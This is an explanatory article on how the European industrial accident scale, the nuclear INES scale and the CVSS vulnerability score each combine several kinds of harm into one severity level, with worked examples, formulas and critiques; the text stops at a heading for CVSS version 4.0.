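# Combining several kinds of harm into one severity level

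## What does a single severity level combine, and who uses it?

A severity scale is a set of ordered grades for accidents, or for faults that could lead to harm. Regulators and safety agencies publish these scales so that people with no training in chemistry or reactor physics can tell a serious event from a minor one. Most serious events cause several kinds of harm, so giving an event a single grade requires a rule for combining them.

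In an invented case, a valve fails at a chemical depot and two tonnes of solvent run into a river. One worker breathes the fumes, and the hospital sends him home the same evening. A waterworks downstream shuts its intake for four hours, which leaves 200 residents without tap water. About 300 kilograms of fish die. The depot loses €200,000 of equipment and spends €30,000 on cleaning up, and the current carries the rest of the solvent away.

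The European scale of industrial accidents has thresholds for all of these effects. BARPI (2017), the French environment ministry's bureau for analysing industrial accidents, prints the full table. To use it, assume that the law permits one gram of the solvent per cubic metre of river water. Assume also that the upper threshold for the substance is 500 tonnes under the Seveso directive, the European Union's law on major chemical hazards. The leak then comes out like this:

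| Dimension | Effects of the leak | Level of each effect | Level of the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous materials released | 2 tonnes, or 0.4% of the Seveso threshold | 2 | 2 |
| Human and social | 1 slight injury; 800 person-hours without water | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Environmental | 300 kg of fish killed; 2 million m³ of water polluted | 2 and 5 | 5 |
| Economic | €200,000 of damage on site; €30,000 of cleaning | 1 and 1 | 1 |

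Each row is a harm dimension, which is one kind of harm or safety significance that a scale rates separately. A criterion is a written test that assigns a level on a dimension, such as "one million to ten million cubic metres of polluted water: level 5". A dimension can have several criteria. Levels are ordered grades, here from 1 to 6. The last column, (2, 2, 5, 1) from top to bottom, is the leak's profile, the list of its levels on all dimensions before anyone combines them.

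The single number the leak gets depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns a profile into one level or score. Taking the highest level gives 5, the average gives 2.5, and the median gives 2. The results range from near the bottom of the scale to near the top, even though nobody disputes the facts about the river or the worker.

The choice of rule also changes which of two events counts as worse. Suppose a warehouse fire has the profile (3, 3, 3, 3). On the European table, a 3 for human consequences can mean two dead workers. If the rule takes the highest level, the leak outranks the fire by 5 to 3, although the leak killed nobody. If it takes the average, the fire outranks the leak by 3 to 2.5. Averaging, unlike taking the maximum, allows compensation, which means that several smaller harms can equal or outrank one larger harm.

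Averaging the European levels has its own problem, because they form an ordinal scale. The numbers give only the order, so differences and sums have no fixed meaning. Going from the bottom of level 3 to the bottom of level 5 takes a hundred times as much polluted water but only ten times as many deaths, and an average treats both as a move of two steps. An average of 2.5 therefore doesn't measure any quantity, although people often average such numbers and the result may agree with what they would have decided anyway.

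### Three scales in use

The European scale of industrial accidents uses 18 criteria to rate an accident's effects and the quantity of dangerous material involved. When European authorities adopted the scale in February 1994, an accident's index was the highest level it reached on any criterion. France has presented the rating as four indices since 2003, according to ARIA, the French accident database.

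The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates the safety significance of events involving radiation, from a lost radioactive source to a reactor accident, on seven levels plus a Level 0 below them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) sets an event's rating at the highest level it reaches in any of three areas: people and the environment, barriers and controls inside a facility, and "defence in depth", meaning the layers of safeguards.

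The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use, rather than accidents or past attacks. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) lists the eight inputs to the CVSS base score, which runs from 0 to 10. Four are about how easy the flaw is to attack, three about how much damage a successful attack would do, and one about whether the attack can cross a security boundary.

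CVSS therefore mixes ease of attack with impact, and a reader who sees only the score cannot separate them. The *User Guide* (2019) from FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, works through two flaws that each reveal an administrator's password. The first lets a stranger obtain the password over a network. The guide counts only a loss of confidentiality, because nothing shows that the stranger has anywhere to use the password. To exploit the second, an attacker must already have an ordinary account on the machine, but can then log in as administrator and read, alter or shut down anything there. The first flaw scores 7.5 and the second 7.8, although the first is easier to exploit and the second has a much greater impact.

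The European scale has no counterpart to ease of attack. Once the solvent is in the river, the level is the same however likely the valve was to fail. INES lies between the two, because a failure of safeguards that hurt nobody but made an accident more likely can still receive a rating, up to Level 3.

### From observation to headline

Between the river and the number in the newspaper there are four steps, and people make choices at each of them.

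Measuring an effect includes deciding which quantity to measure, and that choice can matter more than the accuracy of the measurement. Dead fish can be weighed, but the European method has raters calculate the volume of polluted water by dividing the quantity released by the highest concentration that European rules allow. If two million grams are released and the limit is one gram per cubic metre, the result is two million cubic metres. This is the volume that the spill could bring up to the limit, and a survey of the actual river might find a quite different volume. For nuclear accidents at Level 4 and above, the IAEA manual has criteria based on the radioactive material released as well as on the doses that people received. A well-run evacuation can keep doses low after a very serious accident, so a rating based on doses alone would make the accident look small.

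The measurement then goes into a band. Two million cubic metres and nine million are both level 5 on the European table, while 990,000 is level 4. Rough figures are therefore a problem only near the edge of a band, where an error can change the level. If investigators later found that 900 kilograms of solvent had reached the river instead of two tonnes, the leak would drop a level. If they found eight tonnes, its environmental level would not change.

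Where a dimension has several criteria, the rater next combines their bands into one for that dimension. This step is easy to miss because its output looks like raw data. The environmental entry for the leak is a 5 only because the rule uses the band for water and ignores the band for fish, which was a 2. On the European scale, "Human and social consequences" covers seven criteria, from deaths to hours without electricity, so a 3 in that row could mean two dead workers or a power cut.

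The aggregation rule then combines the dimensions into the headline level. If both of the last two steps take the maximum, the grouping doesn't affect the result, because the highest level is the same however the levels are sorted. Grouping does affect an average. The leak's four dimension levels average 2.5, but the seven separate levels in the table average 2.0. Anyone who proposes averaging harms has to defend the list of dimensions as well as the arithmetic, because splitting one kind of harm into two rows changes the answer.

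CVSS has the same steps in a different order. An analyst chooses a word for each input, such as "none", "low" or "high" for the loss of confidentiality. A formula turns the words into two sub-scores, one for impact and one for ease of attack, and combines these into a single score. The last step turns the score into a named band. In version 3, according to Mell and colleagues, a score of 6.9 is "Medium" and a score of 7.0 is "High".

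### Four uses of a level

INES exists to inform the public. The IAEA manual gives every level a descriptive phrase, from "anomaly" at Level 1 to "major accident" at Level 7, and calls for prompt communication because people speculate when officials are slow. Under the manual, countries should report events at Level 2 or above within 24 hours if possible, with a provisional rating if the facts are incomplete. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) directive *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026) usually gives the agency's offices 48 hours to propose a level once staff have cleared the report for sharing, and also provides for a provisional rating.

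An error in the first public rating is acceptable if someone corrects it and explains the change. Misplacing an event relative to accidents that people remember is worse. The 1986 Chernobyl accident is rated Level 7 and the 1979 Three Mile Island accident Level 5, and the designers of INES took care to rate lesser events well below Chernobyl. Even a correct level needs explanation. IAEA (2018) described a draft revision of the manual with a new chapter on public communication, added because information officers had had difficulties with the scale.

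When severity levels are used to order urgent work, the order matters much more than the exact score. A company with hundreds of known flaws in its systems cannot repair them all this week, so its security team needs to know where to start. Rating a flaw too low is the worse error, because it may leave a system open to attack, while rating it too high only wastes some hours. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) therefore errs toward high scores. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that when a software maker announces a flaw without publishing details, the database's staff assume the worst and score it 10.0. This policy works only while such cases are rare, because flaws that all score 10.0 cannot be ranked against each other. The same page also warns that the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) "is not a measure of risk", since the basic score does not account for what the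 flawed machine is used for, such as running a hospital.

Some severity levels trigger a legal or contractual duty, in which case an error matters only if it moves an event across the threshold. BARPI's *L'évaluation des accidents potentiellement majeurs* explains how French officials use the European scale to help sort events into incidents, accidents and major accidents, the last of which France may have to notify to the European Commission. An event is an accident if it harmed the interests protected by the environmental code, and an incident if it only could have harmed them. Meeting a single listed criterion is enough, so further harm below the thresholds adds nothing. Officials want a quick first assessment because it also determines whether inspectors travel to the site. In the card-payment industry, the threshold is a CVSS score. According to FIRST, merchants who process credit cards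 must demonstrate that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Confusing a 9.1 with a 9.8 therefore has no effect on compliance, but a merchant becomes noncompliant if a 3.9 is mistaken for a 4.0.

The US NRC's *Event Scale* states that the commission does not require nuclear operators to classify events by INES or to use it when they notify authorities outside the plant. The IAEA manual tells countries not to base their emergency response on the scale. Officials may revise a rating a week later, so it is a poor basis for ordering an evacuation.

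Errors in single ratings largely cancel out in statistics if about as many are too high as too low, but a change in the rules partway through a series can distort the results. BARPI counted nearly 50,000 accident summaries in the ARIA database in 2017, with some 1,200 events being added a year. According to ARIA, the collection is not exhaustive and the criteria for including an event keep changing. At some point its staff began to record every accident at high-risk sites and every fatal one at any site under the same legislation, which could by itself raise the number of severe ratings. CVSS changed its labels in a similar way. Under version 2, "High" ran from 7.0 to 10.0. Version 3 moved scores of 9.0 and above into a new "Critical" band, so the count of "High" flaws would have fallen even if every score had stayed the same. The IAEA advises against using INES to compare the safety of countries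 or facilities, partly because there are too few events at Level 2 and above and partly because countries report minor events differently.

People often use one number for several of these purposes. FIRST mentions concerns that people rely on the basic CVSS score where they should fully assess risk. The default score of 10.0 for an undescribed flaw shows how this goes wrong. The score is sensible caution for a team deciding what to repair tonight. But if a card-payment assessor relies on it, a merchant fails because of a flaw that nobody outside the software maker has been able to examine. A yearly count of critical flaws also treats that flaw the same as those that analysts examined and found to be that severe.

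## What happens when the highest criterion decides?

INES rates an event at the highest level it reaches in any of three areas. Under this highest-criterion rule, the area with the highest level is the governing dimension, and the other two have no effect on the result. Other rules apply within the areas, where raters convert units, add quantities and count people before they compare anything.

The criteria below come from the 2008 edition of the manual, which replaced one from 2001. According to the IAEA, the 2018 draft revision drew on the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident and updated the technical data behind the criteria, so some thresholds may change. Under the NRC's January 2026 directive, staff must still rate events by the 2008 edition.

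### Inside the three areas

The first area, people and the environment, covers the radiation that workers and the public received and the radioactive material that escaped. For a large release into the air, raters start with the quantity of each isotope and convert it into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose, because some isotopes are far more dangerous than others. The conversion factor in the IAEA manual is 20 for strontium-90, 40 for caesium-137 and 10,000 for plutonium-239, while noble gases count as zero. Raters then add up the results in terabecquerels, a unit equal to a trillion radioactive decays per second. Level 4 covers totals from some tens of terabecquerels up to about 500, Level 5 up to about 5,000 and Level 6 up to about 50,000. Anything larger is Level 7.

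Suppose a fire releases 400 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 10 of caesium-137. The caesium counts as 400 terabecquerels of iodine. Either release alone would be Level 4, but together they come to 800, which is Level 5. INES therefore allows compensation within one area. Adding is defensible here because iodine and caesium do the same kind of damage and dose gives them a common unit, which a melted reactor core and a dead worker lack.

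For smaller releases and for direct exposure, raters go by the dose that people received, measured in millisieverts, and by the number of people who received it:

| Exposure | Level for one person | One level higher | Two levels higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from radiation, or a dose likely to kill | 4 | more than 3 people | more than 30 people |
| Burns, radiation sickness or similar injury | 3 | more than 3 people | more than 30 people |
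| More than ten times a worker's annual limit | 3 | 10 people | 100 people |
| More than 10 millisieverts to a member of the public, or a worker over the annual limit | 2 | 10 people | 100 people |

Another row assigns Level 1 to doses just above the public's annual limit. Raters work out each row separately and take the highest result, so the highest-criterion rule also applies within this area. In one IAEA example, 15 members of the public each receive 20 millisieverts. The event is Level 3 because the dose gives Level 2 and the number of people exposed adds one level. In a second example, only one of the 15 receives 20 millisieverts and the others receive between 1 and 10. This event is Level 2 because both rows give that result: the single high dose gives Level 2, and the 14 lower doses give Level 1 plus one level for the number of people exposed.

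The number of victims has not always mattered in this way. The summary chart in IAEA's *The International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) User's Manual* (2001) lists a probably fatal exposure of "one or more workers" at Level 4, with no higher level for more deaths. That edition also had separate areas for effects inside and outside the site, and it grouped workers' injuries with damage to the reactor. The newer manual groups workers with the public instead. Under a highest-criterion rule, this regrouping does not change any event's level, but the new headcount rule could.

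The second area, radiological barriers and controls, applies only to plants that hold enough radioactive material for a release at Level 5 or above. Its levels run from 2 to 5. Melting more than a few per cent of a power reactor's fuel is Level 5. If more than about 0.1% of the core's radioactive content escapes from the fuel, the event is Level 4, even if all of it stays inside the building. The criteria for Levels 2 and 3 concern spills and high radiation in places where staff work. A dose rate there above 50 millisieverts an hour is Level 2, and one above 1,000 is Level 3, even if nobody was present.

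The IAEA concedes that the other two areas might seem to cover everything. It keeps this one because a core melt that the building contained would otherwise be rated Level 3, the same as a near accident, and a major spill inside a plant could be rated Level 1. People have to correct a highest-criterion scale this way because it has no weights to adjust. If a type of event ranks too low, they can only move a threshold or add another criterion that the event meets.

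The third area, defence in depth, concerns safeguards that failed or weakened. Most events that INES covers are failures of equipment or procedures, and many of them harm nobody. If raters looked only at actual harm, they would rate the harmless ones Level 0. They therefore also consider how bad the accident could have been if every safeguard had failed, and how many safeguards were still working. For a reactor in operation, they also consider whether anything happened that required the safeguards to work and, if not, how likely that was.

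Raters can then add one level for what the manual calls additional factors, which are poor procedures, a weak safety culture, and a single cause that disabled several safeguards. The guidance on radioactive sources lists signs of a weak safety culture, such as staff breaking a limit without approval, an accumulation of human errors, or a repeat of an event whose lessons the operator ignored. A fault that would be Level 1 at a well-run plant can therefore be Level 2 at a careless one. The IAEA wants an immediate judgement on this point, without a long inquiry, which makes it one of the more subjective parts of a rating. Officials can revise the level after an investigation of the operator's habits.

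The last step is a consistency check. Officials compare the highest level with its general description to see whether that description fits the event. This step involves no calculation and depends on the rater's sense of what an "incident" or a "serious accident" is.

### Why near misses stop at Level 3

The defence-in-depth criterion alone cannot take an event above Level 3, however close the event came to disaster. The IAEA set this limit because such an event made an accident more likely but had no actual consequences. Level 3 is also the highest level that INES calls an incident, and Levels 4 and above are accidents. The limit is lower for activities in which less can go wrong. If the worst possible outcome is Level 4, a near miss gets Level 2 at most, and if the worst is Level 2, it gets Level 1 at most. The theft of a radioactive source can therefore be Level 1, 2 or 3, depending on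 how dangerous the source is.

In choosing these ceilings, the designers had to judge that a given level on one dimension is as severe as the same level on another, a judgement called cross-dimension calibration. NEI Magazine's table of past events lists the 1989 fire at Spain's Vandellòs power station at Level 3 for defence in depth, because it knocked out safety systems and nearly caused an accident. One of the IAEA manual's worked examples, a worker with severe radiation burns to one hand, is Level 3 for people and the environment. On INES, a near accident at a nuclear power station therefore ranks as equal to severe burns to one hand, and as less severe than a single death from radiation. The thresholds have much the same effect as weights, although nobody wrote down a weight for either dimension.

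The ceiling is arguably too low. The designers aimed for each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below it. If that held exactly, a Level 7 accident would be 10,000 times as severe as a Level 3 incident. If severity also meant expected harm, a near miss with a one-in-ten chance of ending at Level 7 would belong at Level 6, and even one with a one-in-a-thousand chance would belong at Level 4.

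For a public announcement, though, the ceiling makes sense. Without it, officials would have to estimate that chance within a day or so of the event, probably with little information, and explain why a plant that had released nothing ranked with the worst accidents in history. The drawback is that the public hears "Level 3" both when one worker has burned his hand and when a power station has nearly had an accident.

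INES also avoids many harder comparisons by leaving out some kinds of events and effects. If a worker at a reactor dies in a fall, or a plant leaks a toxic gas that is not radioactive, the event gets no INES level. The scale does not cover sabotage or harm to patients during treatment. The extent of an evacuation does not affect the level either, partly because authorities may evacuate people as a precaution when the release turns out to be small. All three areas therefore concern radiation that did harm, or that could have escaped and done harm, so their levels are easier to line up than if one area covered financial loss or harm to fish.

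### Three ways to reach Level 5

A worked example in the IAEA manual closely follows the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island without naming the plant. A valve failed and cut the flow of water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but several closed valves blocked their water. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open without the operators knowing. They thought the reactor system still held enough water and turned off the emergency injection pumps. More than 10% of the fuel melted, but the containment building held.

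In the area of people and the environment, the highest dose that anyone off the site could have received was 0.8 millisieverts. Raters can tell from this dose, without measuring the release, that the release was orders of magnitude below Level 4. The dose is also too small to count as an exposure of the public. Workers' doses stayed well below the annual limit, so they count only if they exceeded a stricter target, which countries may set below that limit. Doses above such a target are Level 1 for fewer than 10 workers, Level 2 for 10 to 99 and Level 3 for 100 or more. The worked example mentions no such target, so the rating for this area is Level 0, or Level 3 at most if an unmentioned target was exceeded.

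For barriers and controls, Level 5 requires a few per cent of the fuel to melt. More than 10% melted, so this area gives Level 5. It would have given Level 5 even if all the fuel had melted, because the area has no higher level.

Several safeguards had failed at once, so the level for defence in depth would be high for that area. The worked example doesn't include this level, and raters don't need it, because defence in depth can't be rated above Level 3. The overall level is 5, and barriers and controls is the governing dimension.

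In another example, four deaths led to the same level. A radiotherapy clinic moved to new premises and left behind a machine containing caesium-137, without telling the licensing authority. Two people took the source home, hoping to sell it as scrap, and broke it open. The junkyard owner who bought the remains saw that the material glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look, and several families ended up with fragments the size of rice grains. Eight people developed radiation sickness and four died.

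The caesium release was far too small for Level 4. The manual has a separate test for radioactive sources, which compares the release with a reference quantity for each isotope. Level 4 requires more than 250 times that quantity, and this release was about 2.5 times it. The rating came from the four deaths. One death makes an accident Level 4 and four raise it to Level 5, so with three deaths this accident would have stayed at Level 4.

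A third example resembles the 1957 fire at Windscale in England. A graphite reactor burned and released 500 to 700 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 20 to 40 terabecquerels of caesium-137. With the caesium converted to its iodine-131 equivalent, the total is 1,300 to 2,300 terabecquerels, which makes the accident Level 5 even though nobody suffered burns or radiation sickness.

| Event | People and environment | Barriers and controls | Defence in depth | Overall |
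|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core melt, as at Three Mile Island | 3 at most | 5 | 3 at most | 5 |
| Broken radiotherapy source | 5, from four deaths | does not apply | 3 at most | 5 |
| Graphite reactor fire | 5, from the release | 5 at most | 3 at most | 5 |

The official phrase for Level 5 is "accident with wider consequences". It suits the broken source and the fire, but the core melt at Three Mile Island had hardly any consequences outside the plant. The IAEA's 2001 phrase, "accident with off-site risk", described that accident better but would have been an odd description of four deaths. A phrase that fits all three events would have to be very vague, so the consistency check can catch only gross mistakes.

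### The case for the rule

If INES averaged its three areas, someone would have to decide how much a melted core counts relative to a death, and the more than 60 participating countries would have to accept the answer. Under the highest-criterion rule, they only have to agree on thresholds. Calibrating thresholds still requires judging relative severity, as the burned hand and the Vandellòs fire show, but experts can debate one threshold at a time and test it against known accidents. A weight is harder to discuss because changing it alters the score of every event. Whether taking the maximum is also mathematically sound depends on what the levels measure.

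The rule also works when information is missing, as it nearly always is in the first days after an accident. Once raters have a firm level in one area, that level is a floor, and findings in other areas can raise it but not lower it. Raters didn't need to know the exact release at Three Mile Island. In the IAEA manual's example of a Level 7 accident, whose details match Chernobyl, raters add up the iodine, caesium and strontium and get 5.4 million terabecquerels, about a hundred times the threshold for Level 7. They can then leave out the other isotopes and everyone's individual doses. An average provides no such floor, because raters would have to guess the missing areas or leave them out, and later findings could move the result in either direction. Under the highest-criterion rule, the level can still fall if the first finding was wrong, for example if investigators find that much less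 fuel melted than they had thought.

The best argument for the highest-criterion rule is that minor harms can't lower the rating of a grave one. Suppose a worker dies of radiation exposure at a plant where the barriers held and one safeguard had a minor fault, giving a profile of (4, 0, 1). The rule rates this event at Level 4, however well the equipment worked. The average is below 2, so averaging would make the death an anomaly or at most an incident. Three Mile Island's profile was at most (3, 5, 3), which averages about 3.7, so a core melt would fall short of Level 4, where accidents begin. Adding an area in which nothing happened would lower the average further.

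A level that rests on one criterion is also easy to explain. A journalist can understand a reason like "more than a few per cent of the fuel melted" and check it with another expert. If the level came from a weighted sum, officials would have to defend every weight.

### Harms that make no difference

The main objection is that once one area has set the level, further harms at or below that level don't change it. In an example from the IAEA manual, a reactor overheats, about half of its fuel pins fail, and about 0.5% of the core's radioactive content escapes from the fuel. That is Level 4 for barriers and controls. Radioactive material equivalent to 42 terabecquerels of iodine-131 also escapes from the plant, which is Level 4 for people and the environment, and police evacuate everyone within two kilometres. The accident is rated Level 4 overall, as it would have been if no radioactive material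 had escaped from the plant.

Suppose that at Three Mile Island three workers had died of radiation exposure, which is Level 4, and 100 people living nearby had each received 15 millisieverts, which is also Level 4. The accident would still be Level 5, even though almost anyone would call it far worse than the real one, in which nobody received a dose above the legal limits.

Defenders of the rule can reply that INES is a communication tool, which the IAEA advises against using to compare safety performance. If nobody is fined or loses a licence because of a level, leaving some harms out of it does little damage. The omission is also smaller than it looks if each level is ten times as severe as the one below, because three equally severe harms together are then less than half a level above one alone.

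The reply holds for league tables, because anyone who ranks operators by their INES levels is misusing the scale. It is weaker when people compare two accidents, because INES exists partly to help them do that, and the IAEA compares Three Mile Island with Chernobyl. Someone who reads that a new accident is "Level 5, like Three Mile Island" will reasonably think the two are about equally bad. The argument that adding up the harms makes less than half a level of difference doesn't defend the rule here either, because it holds only if the thresholds in different areas match in severity. A core melt that hurt nobody and an accident that killed four people are both Level 5, and many people would not accept that they are equally severe.

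The accompanying text has to supply what the level leaves out. The IAEA asks officials to report confirmed injuries, the number of people exposed and any protective measures, and to say clearly when there were no consequences for people or the environment. National officers also record the basis for the rating on the form they send to colleagues in other countries, but the public does not receive this explanation. Publishing the dimension that determined the level next to the level itself would take almost no effort, and would let readers know whether a Level 5 meant melted fuel or four deaths.

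## What happens when a formula combines the dimensions?

INES gives a core melt the same level whether or not radiation also killed three workers. CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, instead uses a formula that counts almost every harm, so small harms can add up to a higher score. For this, someone had to assign a number to each harm and to how easy each flaw is to attack.

### The equations of version 3.1

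A calculator first replaces the analyst's words for the eight inputs with numbers, which Mell and colleagues list:

| Input | Number for each word |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV): where the attacker must be | network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical contact 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR): the access an attacker needs beforehand | none 0.85; low 0.62 (0.68); high 0.27 (0.5) |
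| User interaction (UI): whether a user must do something | none 0.85; required 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Scope | no number |

Integrity is lost when an attacker can alter data, and availability when an attacker can slow the system or shut it down. Scope, the input about security boundaries, determines which equations apply, and the numbers in brackets are for flaws with changed scope. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the calculation, which in simpler notation is:

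```
L = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Scope unchanged:
  Impact = 6.42 × L
  Score  = Impact + Exploitability

Scope changed:
  Impact = 7.52 × (L − 0.029) − 3.25 × (L − 0.02)^15
  Score  = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)
```

The calculator caps the score at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. A flaw with no impact scores 0.

L combines the three losses. The calculation starts with an intact system, and each High loss removes 56% of what remains, while each Low loss removes 22%. The same expression gives the probability that at least one of three independent events happens, although 0.56 isn't a probability here. Multiplying L by 6.42 gives an impact of at most 5.9 points.

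Exploitability adds at most 3.9 points. The formula multiplies its four numbers, so each obstacle removes a fixed percentage of the exploitability score. High attack complexity removes 43%, which is 1.7 points for the easiest network attack but 0.4 for an otherwise identical attack that needs physical contact.

The formula then adds impact to exploitability. Expected harm would be probability times damage, so it would fall towards zero as an attack became nearly impossible. A CVSS score can't fall that far. For example, a flaw that gives complete control of a machine still scores 6.0 even if the attacker needs administrator privileges, physical access and a user's help, and the attack complexity is high.

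The usual example of changed scope is a website flaw that lets an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser. If the visitor has to click on something, and the losses of confidentiality and integrity are both Low, the score is 6.1. With unchanged scope it would be 5.4. The term raised to the 15th power makes no difference to this flaw's score. For High losses, it subtracts 0.0003 points of impact if there is one, 0.09 if there are two and 0.6 if there are three.

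### Three flaws compared

Suppose three flaws are equally easy to attack and differ only in the damage they cause. An attacker can reach each of them over a network, with low complexity and without privileges or help from a user, and scope is unchanged. Each flaw's exploitability is then 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89.

| Flaw | Losses | L | Impact | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
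| Data theft | High for confidentiality only | 0.560 | 3.60 | 7.48 | 7.5 |
| Minor damage | Low for all three | 0.525 | 3.37 | 7.26 | 7.3 |
| Takeover | High for all three | 0.915 | 5.87 | 9.76 | 9.8 |

Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in widely used encryption software, is a real case of data theft. It let strangers read servers' memory, and *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017) gives its score as 7.5. Takeover was the most common combination of inputs in NVD in January 2021, accounting for 9,979 of the 73,446 flaws scored under version 3.1.

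The formula scores takeover higher than data theft, and three Low losses higher than one. If only the highest loss counted, each pair would tie. One Low loss scores 5.3, three score 7.3, and one High loss scores 7.5. This is compensation, since the added Lows nearly make up for the lack of a High. Three Lows fall short of one High only because of the constants. If a Low were worth 0.24 instead of 0.22, both would score 7.5.

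Each additional loss adds less than the one before. The first High rating adds 3.6 points of impact, the second adds 1.6 and the third adds 0.7. That seems reasonable, since an attacker who can already read and change everything on a machine gains little from also being able to switch it off.

Giving the three kinds of loss equal weight is harder to defend. Heartbleed could expose passwords and encryption keys, yet it scores the same as a flaw that only lets strangers crash a server. CVSS's optional environmental metrics let an organisation correct for this by multiplying each loss by 1.5 or 0.5, depending on how much it matters there. The crash flaw then scores 9.3 for a company that can't tolerate any downtime and 5.7 for one where downtime hardly matters. NVD doesn't publish environmental scores, because they depend on the organisation, so people who only look up a score get the equal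 weights. In Manion's chart of version 2 scores from CERT/CC, a vulnerability-response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, 47% of flaws were "High" on the base score but only 8% after the environmental adjustment.

The formula lets impact and ease of attack fully compensate for each other. A takeover flaw that requires physical contact with the machine gets 5.87 points for impact and 0.91 for exploitability, for a score of 6.8, or "Medium". The minor-damage flaw scores 7.3, which is "High". An organisation that repairs flaws in order of score would therefore fix the minor-damage flaw first. That order may well be right for a server in a locked room but wrong for a laptop that its owner takes on trains.

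### Where the constants come from

Mell and colleagues describe how the constants, such as 0.56 for a High loss, came from a fitting exercise in 2014 and 2015 rather than from measurement. The CVSS Special Interest Group, the committee that maintains the system for FIRST, took a set of real flaws, chose the input words for each, and used its members' judgement to label each flaw Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High or Critical. Outside mathematicians then had to find an equation that put every labelled flaw into the right range of scores, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for High. There were five labels but only four ranges, so the mathematicians could put a MedLow flaw in either Low or Medium, and a MedHigh flaw in either Medium or High. Manion summarises the method by saying that experts rank severity and "then create math to fit".

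No equation the committee tried fitted all the labels. Adjusting a constant to fix one score pushed others out of their ranges, sometimes by more than the original error. The committee therefore accepted errors of up to half a point, so a flaw that its experts had labelled High could score 9.3, which is Critical. Errors of this size matter wherever people use a cut-off. For example, a flaw the experts considered Low could score 4.4, which is enough to make a card-payment merchant noncompliant.

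The committee also tested the equation on some unlabelled combinations and was satisfied with the results. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the data are not public.

The formula has been adjusted to spread scores out as well as to match expert judgement. A history of version 2 by CVSS-SIG, the same committee, says that statisticians from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped rework the formula of the time, partly because scores were bunching at a few values. A wider spread makes a long list easier to sort, but it doesn't show that the flaws differ in severity as much as their scores do.

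### Arithmetic on ordered words

In 2018 Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute published *Towards Improving CVSS*, a critique of the scoring system. They argued that too many organisations treat the base score as a measure of their own risk, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. They also criticised CVSS's arithmetic, and all five repeated that criticism in a 2021 article.

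The inputs are ordered categories. Everyone can agree that an attack over a network is easier than one that needs physical contact, but this order doesn't determine what numbers to use. If FIRST had given physical contact 0.4 instead of 0.2, the four attack vectors would still be in the right order. But the takeover flaw that needs physical contact would score 7.8 instead of 6.8, above the minor-damage flaw's 7.3. The ranking of these two flaws therefore depends on a number that the specification doesn't justify.

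According to Mell and colleagues, the critics also objected that the numbers create exchange rates between unrelated things, such as the complexity of an attack and the loss of confidential data. The critics compared the specification's reasoning to the claim that "faster + fastest = 6".

Mell and colleagues concede most of this in a 2022 report for NIST that is in effect a reply. They agree that such arithmetic is usually invalid and that nobody has justified the form of the equation. But they think it is acceptable if people use the scores only to rank flaws. They would then treat the equation as a black box and judge it by whether it ranks the flaws correctly.

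They tested this with 66 combinations of inputs, which covered 90% of the flaws that NVD had scored under version 3.1. Twelve members of the CVSS committee compared the combinations in pairs, rating one as much less severe than the other, less severe, equal, more severe or much more severe. They were to go by their own opinion, not existing scores. Software chose the pairs so that each expert could sort all 66 without comparing every pair. The sorting took 3.5 hours on average.

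A voting procedure merged the 12 rankings into one. If two experts ranked a pair of combinations in opposite orders, the procedure replaced their two votes with one vote for "equal". It accepted the best-supported judgements first and dropped later ones that contradicted them. This produced 16 groups, ordered from least to most severe.

The experts had given no scores, so the researchers had to work out scores that agreed with the experts' ranking. Many sets did, and the researchers looked for one as close as possible to the equation's scores. The two sets differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. The equation put 65 of the 66 combinations in the right severity band. It gave the other one 6.8, just below "High", while the ranking implied about 7.2.

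The two headline differences come from separate searches. The scores with an average difference of 0.13 have a largest difference of 0.70, while those with a largest difference of 0.40 have an average of 0.17. Both results are small on a 10-point scale. However, the method favours CVSS, because the researchers measured the distance to the nearest acceptable scores rather than to scores the experts had chosen. The merged ranking also does not show some of the disagreement between experts, two of whom differed on 22.5% of pairs on average.

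The test answers part of the critique. An equation with arbitrary constants could easily have produced a ranking that these experts rejected, and this one didn't. But the experts belonged to the committee that maintains the equation. All 12 also co-authored the report, including Spring, the critique's lead author. If the committee overrates network attacks, both its members and its equation will overrate them, and the difference will still be 0.13. To find such an error, researchers would need an independent record of how much damage flaws cause. NIST (2022) said in its notice on the draft report that no such "ground truth" had been available, and asked readers to suggest sources of data.

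The experts also compared lists of input words rather than actual flaws, so the test can't show whether the words describe flaws well. Heartbleed and any other flaw with the same words counted as one item. 2,430 combinations with a score above zero remain untested. Each is rare, but together they make up about a tenth of the flaws in the database.

Even a perfect result would justify using the scores only to rank flaws. It wouldn't justify a manager's claim that the company is safer because its average score fell from 7.1 to 6.4, or that a flaw scoring 8 is twice as bad as one scoring 4.

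### Version 4.0

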